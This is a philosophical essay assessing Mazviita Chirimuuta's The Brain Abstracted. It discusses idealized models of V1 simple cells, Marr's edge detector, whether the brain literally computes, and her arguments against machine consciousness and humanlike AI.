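In 1988, the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward argued that scientific theories explain phenomena rather than raw data. Their example was the melting point of lead. Thermometer readings vary a little because of uncontrolled factors in the laboratory, so scientists average them. A theory should explain why lead melts at the temperature it does, but it doesn't need to explain each reading. Bogen and Woodward thought that the phenomenon exists in nature whether or not anyone averages the readings.

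Chirimuuta agrees that models explain phenomena, but she thinks the example is misleading in neuroscience. Some of the variation between trials comes from the instruments, but much of it comes from the animal's attention and behaviour and from ongoing activity in the cortex, even under anaesthesia. This variation may be useful to the brain, and whether it counts as noise depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain.

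She takes the word "pattern" from Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1991 that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete listing of the data. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* connects this idea with mathematical theories of data compression and suggests a Kantian reading of it. Chirimuuta considers Dennett's position "semirealist" and close to her own. She is further from Angela Potochnik, who thinks idealized models represent real causal patterns that exist whether or not anyone can discern them. For Potochnik, an idealization helps people see one pattern by removing others that do not interest them.

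In *Ideal patterns and non-factive understanding*, Chirimuuta (2022) argues that this commitment weakens Potochnik's own account of understanding. Both philosophers defend a non-factive account, on which a model can help people understand something without being true of it. Critics object that a model without the idealizations might in principle provide understanding that is also true. If the pattern exists independently of researchers, it is hard to see why scientists should not aim for that model. Chirimuuta replies that the pattern depends partly on how researchers collect and process the data, so no wholly independent pattern exists for the model to describe.

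### Causal and constitutive dependence

Chirimuuta thinks ideal patterns depend on scientists constitutively as well as causally, because scientists process and interpret the data in ways that the system itself does not settle. A constellation depends on people in roughly this way, since the stars are there anyway but make up the Plough only because people group them together. If the dependence were only causal, she writes in a footnote on page 129, ideal patterns would be "as concretely real as any material artifact". She is anticipating a realist who might accept all this laboratory work and still say that the simple cell is as real as a dairy cow, which also owes its form partly to people.

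Most steps in the simple cell's history show only causal dependence. Anaesthesia and plain stimuli change how the cortex behaves, and a realist can say that the linear model is approximately true of an anaesthetised cortex looking at bars. Selecting responsive cells makes it risky to generalise to other cells, but it does not make the selected cells depend on anyone's interpretation. Averaging is less clear. The average of three trials is a fact about those trials, but someone has to decide to treat it as the cell's response and the variation around it as noise.

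The division into simple and complex cells is better evidence for Chirimuuta. Mata and Ringach recorded from about 300 neurons in anaesthetised macaques and mapped their ON and OFF regions directly, with bright and dark dots. Most of their measures of overlap produced two clusters of cells, as F1/F0 did. But when they measured the distance between the regions relative to the regions' size, they found only one cluster. A model in which this distance varied continuously could reproduce both results. The same population can therefore look like two types or a continuum, and the recordings do not determine which measure researchers should use to define a type.

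A realist can answer that both results are true of the cells. The threshold that helps to produce the two clusters is a property of the neuron, and since neurons communicate mainly by spikes, a division in their spiking may matter to the brain even if there is none in their voltages. *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* also reports the same classification whether cells are sorted by their response to gratings or by maps of their receptive fields. But this agreement doesn't establish that the classes are distinct, because two methods can divide a continuum at the same point. Fournier, Monier and colleagues, in *Hidden Complexity of Synaptic Receptive Fields in Cat V1*, describe it as an open question whether the two classes reflect a division in the inputs that the cells receive.

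The case supports constitutive dependence for the boundary between simple and complex cells, but much less clearly for the response of any one cell. A neuron that fires when light falls on one strip and stops when it falls on the next does so however researchers classify it. Chirimuuta says that the simple cell is neither fictional nor merely an artefact, since the categories are suggested by what neurons actually do in the lab. She also stresses that the cortex contributes by adapting to the experiment. That is a good reason not to call the simple cell an invention, but it does not support the constitutive claim, because adaptation is a causal process.

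### How much the standard model explains

Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked in 2006 whether simple and complex cells are real categories or results of how researchers stimulated neurons and analysed the data. Chirimuuta rejects the choice between these options, but she draws on their criticisms. They objected to the biased selection of cells and stimuli, and to theories based on measures such as F1/F0. They also argued that input from the thalamus accounts for only 35 percent of the behaviour of neurons in V1's main input layer, and that connections within the cortex account for the rest. They thought the real test of a model was whether it could predict responses to natural scenes, and estimated that the standard model accounts for about 15 percent of what neurons in V1 do. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen presents this ignorance as an opportunity for new theories.

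Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, later tried to avoid some of these biases. They recorded from all layers of V1 in anaesthetised cats watching natural films, and analysed all 103 cells that fired more than once per second on average. They tested how well several models predicted when a cell would fire on a single trial, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A flexible nonlinear model predicted firing better than the linear one for 94 of the cells, but most scores stayed close to chance. With a cut-off of 0.6, which they admitted was arbitrary, 62 percent of cells in layer 4 but only 8 percent in layer 6 counted as visually responsive.

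These scores don't provide a new figure to replace the 15 percent. They also don't show that the models alone were at fault, because the cats' responsiveness to the films changed over a few minutes. That change fits Chirimuuta's argument well, since she thinks the standard model leaves out how the brain keeps changing.

### The realist's appeal to capacities

A realist can say that the experiments on the simple cell revealed a stable capacity for linear summation, which other influences hide in natural conditions. Similarly, physicists cannot predict where a banknote dropped from a tall building will land, because the wind interferes. They do not give up classical mechanics for that reason, since gravity still acts on the note. Chirimuuta takes the banknote example from Nancy Cartwright, who has defended this view of what experiments reveal.

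Chirimuuta answers on page 137 that the cell's responses change too much between conditions to support such a claim. One can always posit a hidden disposition that the experiment only partly reveals, but she regards this as empty if it does not help predict what the cell will do elsewhere. Later studies give her some support. Cells that respond steadily to a high-contrast grating can respond in bursts when the contrast is lower, which raises their F1/F0 ratio towards the range for simple cells. *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex* describes a mouse neuron in which this change was too large to result from the drop in spike count alone. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* traces such changes to the cells' inputs as well.

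But other experiments have found the kind of stability the realist needs. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* identified the feature to which each simple cell responded best, compared the cell's sensitivity to it in natural images and in random patterns, and unexpectedly found no difference. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) cites evidence that the activity of single V1 neurons predicts, better than chance, which orientation a monkey reports seeing, even when the image contains no oriented signal. This suggests that these neurons' orientation preferences matter to the monkey as well as to the physiologist.

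Both results show that a claim about a stable capacity need not be empty, since researchers can test it by changing the conditions. They are not enough to defend the whole linear model, because the first concerns sensitivity to one feature and the second concerns orientation rather than how a cell adds up light. Chirimuuta is right that the classic experiments could not establish stable capacities by themselves. But her stronger claim, that hidden invariance is "an unwarranted posit", should be judged separately for each capacity.

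### Why a false model was useful

The standard model also influenced the design of artificial networks. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima took inspiration from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy to build the neocognitron, a network for recognising patterns. It was the ancestor of the deep convolutional networks that later succeeded at recognising text, objects and faces. Some units in these networks perform the computations that the standard model attributed to neurons in V1. Some neuroscientists have cited the networks' success in defence of the model, although the model is well known to leave out the many connections that run back to V1 from other parts of the brain.

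Chirimuuta explains the theory's success by calling it a good caricature. It exaggerated some features of V1 and ignored others, which made it simple enough to understand and use. An engineer needs a design that works in a machine, and the machine can work even if no animal sees that way. She contrasts this with the earlier theory that behaviour is built from reflexes, which was also very simple but did not give the control over behaviour that its supporters had promised.

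A realist can answer that this simplification worked, like other successful ones, because it contained some truths. Neurons in V1 do respond to oriented edges, and some do tolerate small shifts in position. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a general version of this view against Catherine Elgin, another non-factivist, and argues that a strictly factive theory of understanding can explain how false theories and idealizations help science to progress. The realist's answer seems plausible for Fukushima's network, because he borrowed an arrangement that physiologists had inferred from real cells. But that doesn't show that the rest of the model was true, or that the machines' success is evidence about the parts of V1 he did not copy.

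Artificial networks are also now among the best predictors of how visual neurons respond to natural images. This is more direct evidence of some resemblance to the brain than their success at recognising faces. Chirimuuta finds it ironic that neuroscientists who gave up the simple cell because it was artificial now often study an artificial network in place of the brain.

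## Whether the brain is a computer

Neuroscientists who study an artificial network in place of the brain usually assume that both compute. On the literal interpretation of computational models, the brain performs the computations a successful model describes. Chirimuuta thinks most neuroscientists hold this view, if "computer" covers any system that encodes inputs as representations and transforms them into outputs by some algorithm. Those who complain that the brain is not a computer often mean only that it is not a digital machine working one step at a time. Chirimuuta defends the analogical interpretation, on which scientists can usefully compare the brain with a computer but should not infer that it is one.

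The comparison owes much to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They treated neurons as simple devices that add up their inputs and either fire or stay silent, and showed that small groups of them could act as logic gates. McCulloch later called brains "a very ill-understood variety of computing machines".

Chirimuuta thinks the theory that the brain is a computer is popular because it lets researchers ignore so much. Someone who wants to know what makes a neuron fire could block its ion channels, stimulate its receptors or alter any of its many proteins. Even 20 such factors, each either normal or blocked, give more than a million combinations to test. A hypothesis about what the neuron is for shortens the list. A researcher who assumes that it processes signals can start with total excitation minus total inhibition and class most of the remaining chemistry as metabolic support.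 Chirimuuta accepts that this is a great help, but she doubts that the brain itself contains the same division between processing and support.

### Marr and Ullman's edge detector

Her main example in chapter 4 is a model of how the visual system finds edges, which David Marr and Shimon Ullman published in 1981. The model blurs the image with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve whose width is σ:

G(x) = e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

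It then takes the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions. The two steps are equivalent to a single filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, written ∇²G. Along a single line, the Laplacian is the second derivative, so the filter is G″(x).

Suppose that brightness jumps by h at x = 0. Blurring turns the jump into a smooth ramp, and the slope of the ramp at any point is h·G(x). The second derivative is the slope of that slope:

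response = h·G′(x) = −(h·x/σ²)·G(x)

If σ = 1 and h = 10, the response rises to about 2.4 at x = −1 and then falls to about −2.4 at x = 1, and the point where it crosses zero marks the edge. In the model, a dark edge with h = −10 produces an equal and opposite response, about −2.4 at x = −1 and 2.4 at x = 1.

Marr and Ullman compared this output with recordings from cells in the retina and thalamus of cats. Since a cell cannot fire at a negative rate, Marr cautiously proposed that on-centre and off-centre cells divide the positive and negative values between them. The recordings have peaks at the edges, as the model predicts, but a light edge on a grey background produces a stronger response than a dark one. Marr did not mention this difference, and his model leaves it out. Chirimuuta argues that he treated it as noise, and that another modeller would have been equally justified in treating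 it as signal. On her view, the pattern common to the model and the cells is an ideal pattern because it depends partly on that choice.

The example is good evidence that modellers choose what to include, but weaker evidence against the literal interpretation. A modeller could include the difference by amplifying light steps by half before filtering. The light edge would then give peaks of about 3.6 and −3.6, the dark edge would still give 2.4, and neither zero crossing would move. Someone interested in where the edges are could therefore say that the cells perform roughly Marr's computation, and that Marr left out a detail irrelevant to it.

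Egan's *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* defends a literal reading of this kind. She grants that the model is idealized, since physical systems are noisy and have much more causal organisation than edge detection requires. But she thinks it is meant to describe literally the organisation that enables an animal to detect edges. Chirimuuta can reply that the recordings also fit the claim that the cells behave somewhat like the model. Since the recordings fit both readings, she needs other reasons to prefer hers.

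### The case for analogy

Anyone who claims that the brain is literally a computer has to explain what makes it true that a physical system performs one computation rather than another. Suppose a stone passes through several physical states as it warms in the sun. Someone could label the first state "2 + 3" and the last "5", and say that the stone has done a sum. With other labels, it would have done a different sum. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised versions of this problem, and philosophers have proposed theories of implementation to rule out such trivial cases. Chirimuuta points out that all these theories are controversial. She does not need one, because she does not claim that the brain implements any computation.

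A common answer is that the labels have to match the system's causal structure. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 3 will also give 7 for 3 + 4, while the stone has no comparable way of responding to new numbers. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Chirimuuta also adopts a causal requirement to exclude such trivial cases. The problem is therefore less severe than the stone example suggests, but a brain has many causal structures, and a literalist still has to say which of them count.

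In the 2026 symposium on the book, Danielle Williams defends a form of computationalism (the claim that part of cognition is computation) meant to avoid this problem. Haueis reports that she draws on mechanistic and analogical accounts, on which a cognitive system can compute without literally implementing the descriptions in scientists' models. In an earlier commentary, Williams explains that on the mechanistic account, physical computation is understood in terms of a system's mechanisms, instead of a mapping from mathematical states to physical ones. In *Two senses of medium independence*, she separates two senses of "abstract". A Turing machine is abstract because it is a mathematical object, whereas a sketch of a mechanism is abstract because it omits details. A sketch can be accurate even if the mechanism does not realise any mathematical object.

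Chirimuuta doubts that the mechanistic account can do without implementation. She also uses the distinction between the two senses in her own argument that neuroscientists' models are abstract because they omit details, and that this is no evidence that the brain runs a formal system. This is a fair objection to people who infer a formal system from a model, but it does not exclude Williams's position that the brain computes without matching the model exactly. The implementation problem is therefore a stronger objection to some literalists than to computationalism as a whole.

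Literalism also implies that different materials could support the same cognition. A person, a mechanical calculator and a laptop can all multiply 653 by 10, which philosophers call multiple realization. If cognition consists of computations, one might expect to find multiple realization in nature too. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that evidence for this is lacking, while others disagree. Chirimuuta claims only that an interpretation that doesn't need this evidence has an advantage. The advantage is small, because a literalist can hold that other materials could support cognition even if evolution never used them. According to Haueis, Williams suggests that one could also accept multiple realizability but deny that AI systems realize cognition in a strong sense.

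Chirimuuta compares the computational brain with the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus. Physicists find it useful to treat a nucleus as a drop of liquid, but they do not conclude that it is one. They therefore do not need to explain what makes a nucleus liquid, or why models that do not treat it as liquid also predict well. The comparison clarifies her position, but the cases differ in that nuclear physicists have successful alternatives to the liquid-drop model, whereas Chirimuuta describes the computational theory as the best developed one in current neuroscience.

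Mark Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, objects that an idealized description can still be about literal computing. People say a pocket calculator computes addition, which is defined for every pair of numbers, although the device can only handle numbers up to a certain length. Programmers describe what a computer does by the code they wrote, although the compiler, which translates that code for the machine, may have reordered and rewritten much of it.

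Chirimuuta agreed that idealization alone does not settle whether the brain is a computer. She replied that people know a calculator computes because they built it so that its causal structure would fit the computation, and asked why anyone should think evolution works like a computer engineer. Sprevak suggested that natural selection might tune brains to solve the problems of survival. Chirimuuta responded that digital computers are designed to keep function separate from material, while in living things the two are usually interdependent. She thinks a model of the brain is like a weather simulation, which helps to predict a storm but does not reproduce one. Mohan Matthen, who joined the exchange, pointed out that the lack of a designer does not show that the brain's states have no computational interpretation. He seems right, because the designer's intentions explain how people know that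 a calculator adds, but it would still add if everyone forgot them.

Chirimuuta's last reason is that literalists set aside biological differences too early. Engineers design computer hardware to stay the same as it is used, but neurons change as they metabolise and as the animal learns. Engineers also give each part of a machine a definite function, while a part of the brain may have several. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that life may be the bridge between matter and mind. Researchers are unlikely to explore that possibility if they assume from the start that a nonliving machine could have every cognitive capacity of an animal. That is a good reason to keep studying the biology, whether or not it turns out to be essential to cognition.

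### Declining to infer and denying

In chapter 4, Chirimuuta calls the analogical interpretation "a doctrine of restraint". Someone who accepts it declines to infer that the brain computes, without denying that it does. All her arguments in that chapter are compatible with the brain being a computer. But on page 247 she writes that the brain "is not, literally, an evolved computer", which is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.

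In *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, Burnston (2024) criticises Chirimuuta for making such claims without qualification. He argues that if scientists and philosophers always describe the brain from within some framework, then she can make these claims only from within another framework, and should not treat that framework as closer to the truth. Chirimuuta is more careful in the 2026 paper, where she says she intends to be neutral on whether information processing in the brain counts as computation.

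Burnston also says that Chirimuuta neglects analogue computation, because she ties computation too closely to algorithms with separate stages. An analogue computer represents quantities by physical magnitudes, such as the angle of a disc. Neuroscientists now often describe the changing activity of a population of neurons as a computation, even when they cannot divide it into steps. In her exchange with Sprevak and Matthen, Chirimuuta said that her argument concerns digital computers, the kind that most people know and that current models run on. She allowed that brains may be much more like analogue computers, in which structure and function are more closely connected.

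Her 2026 paper develops this contrast with the example of a person signalling with one arm. The arm carries one bit of information if only "up" and "down" count, and three bits if observers can tell eight angles apart. The analogue code uses more of the arm's physical properties, which makes it harder to transfer to a different object. Chirimuuta does not conclude that the brain is an analogue computer, but she allows that it might be. If it is, the brain is literally a computer, though of a less familiar kind.

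### From misplaced concreteness to machine consciousness

In chapter 9, Chirimuuta argues that people who interpret computational models literally commit what Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, the mistake of taking an abstraction for the concrete thing it was drawn from. She thinks the mistake does little harm in ordinary science, because another researcher with a different model is likely to notice what the first one left out. It does more harm in philosophy, where people want to know what vision or consciousness is, and may take a modeller's simplification for a discovery about the mind.

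Chirimuuta illustrates this with core object recognition, the ability of people and other primates to recognise an object within about 100 milliseconds. Deep convolutional networks can match human performance on this task, and researchers explain the ability by features that the networks share with the visual cortex. Chirimuuta assumes that present-day machines are not conscious, so consciousness cannot be one of the shared features and the explanation has to leave it out, even though people are normally conscious of the objects they recognise. A literalist should find this puzzling, because the model is supposed to capture what recognition essentially is. On the analogical interpretation it is unsurprising, because the modellers chose to ignore the differences between brains and machines.

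As Chirimuuta acknowledges, this gap concerns what computational models can explain, not what kinds of thing can be conscious. To argue for her stronger claim, she discusses a thought experiment that Susan Schneider takes from David Chalmers. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Since the devices preserve the neurons' functions, it seems implausible that consciousness would fade or suddenly stop along the way. The resulting silicon "isomorph", which has the same functional organisation as the original brain, would then be conscious too.

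Chirimuuta rejects the assumption that an inorganic device could perfectly replace a neuron. She thinks people find it plausible because they know simple models, such as maps of receptive fields, and suppose that these capture everything a neuron does. A perfect substitute would have to reproduce even tiny fluctuations in membrane voltage, at least as precisely as cognition requires, so she concludes that it would have to be something like another living cell. She compares this to Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose only perfect map was as large as the empire. She grants that a silicon isomorph may be logically possible but argues that the actual laws of nature rule it out. Her claim covers only inorganic machines, and she leaves open whether people could build conscious machines from living material.

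The argument works against Chalmers and Schneider, who need the substitute neurons to show that a silicon brain would be conscious. It does not establish that inorganic machines cannot be conscious. Chirimuuta moves from "there is no reason to think" that silicon could do a neuron's job to the claim that it cannot. She also mentions evidence that neurons maintain their performance when their membrane composition changes, so the substitute might not have to be perfect. Even if no machine could duplicate a human brain, one might still be conscious. To rule this out, she would need to know which features of living brains produce consciousness, and she says its basis is unknown.

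Burnston lists Chirimuuta's denial of machine consciousness among the claims that are inconsistent with her own view. He thinks she can say only that identifying consciousness with computation is a mistake. Anil Seth defends a more cautious form of biological naturalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism, and considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

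### Messiness or energy efficiency

In the 2026 symposium, Zed Adams and Jake Browning distinguish two arguments for the view that only living systems have minds. As Haueis describes them, the "too messy" argument is that chemical processes within and between neurons affect thought and are too entangled for a digital system to emulate. The "too neat" argument is that living systems use far less energy than the best computers. Adams and Browning ask which one Chirimuuta endorses and whether the two arguments are compatible.

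Her argument about isomorphs relies on the brain's messiness. Her 2026 paper does not mention Adams and Browning, but it suggests how their argument and hers could fit together. According to figures Chirimuuta quotes there, the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. Nervous systems take a lot of resources to build and run, so she expects evolution to have used whatever properties of living cells could carry information efficiently, which would explain why brains are messy. Most of a digital computer's physical properties play no part in its computation, and keeping them from interfering takes energy, for example to run fans.

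She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description accounts for all its known functional capacities and people can implement that description in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemical signalling and reproduce only some of its capacities. A description of every relevant molecule might reproduce the rest, but she expects that running it would take far too many resources. She concludes that the brain is practically medium dependent, and that humanlike general AI, including consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware.

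This is a weaker conclusion than the one in the book. The resources needed for a simulation can fall, and using them inefficiently does not make a machine unconscious. Chirimuuta notes that researchers have yet to estimate how much computing the simulation would take, and that an extremely simplified model of the cortex has performed surprisingly well. Her account of signalling also suggests that some processes depend less on their material than others. Most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, but over long distances neurons use spikes, which require more. Spikes resemble digital signals in being all-or-nothing events.

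### The locomotive argument

In Chapter 9, Chirimuuta also argues against expecting larger AI systems to develop humanlike minds. She imagines Victorians who see that steam locomotives pull heavy loads better than any horse, and predict that later engines will leap fences and compete in dressage. The prediction is absurd because a locomotive does only one of the things a horse does, on tracks that people have laid for it. She thinks AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, resembles a person in one respect, and ChatGPT does in another. She expects such comparisons to fail for tasks the machines were not designed for.

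This argument depends on AI systems being narrow specialists, whereas the argument about isomorphs concerns what silicon can do at all. Leading systems are no longer so narrow. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects of many kinds and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, a single general-purpose model. The comparison with hauling already fit ChatGPT poorly, because people can put almost any intellectual task into words.

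Part of the argument still holds. A machine that does many human jobs may still do them differently from a brain, just as a locomotive that jumped fences would not be a horse. Its success also would not show that it is conscious. Chirimuuta observes that engineers who hope to make a machine conscious by adding abilities cannot say which ability would do it. Her 2026 position also fits the new systems better, because she allows that artificial networks may have an "alien" form of information processing that people may wish to call intelligence.

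She also denies that machines understand anything. In one of her examples, a network classified a photograph as a beagle with 70 percent confidence, then as an ostrich with 99 percent confidence after someone added a pattern invisible to people. Image networks often rely on texture, while people rely mainly on shape and know that a shaved cat is still a cat. Chirimuuta thinks that people have an informal theory of what things essentially are, whereas a network has only statistics. But researchers have gotten a network to classify by shape by changing its training images, so this failure may be due more to the training than to a limit of machines in general. Her deeper reason is that understanding is an activity of living beings, which act for themselves and so find meaning in the things around them. Mistakes about beagles do not support that claim, just as better performance at freelance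 work does not refute it.
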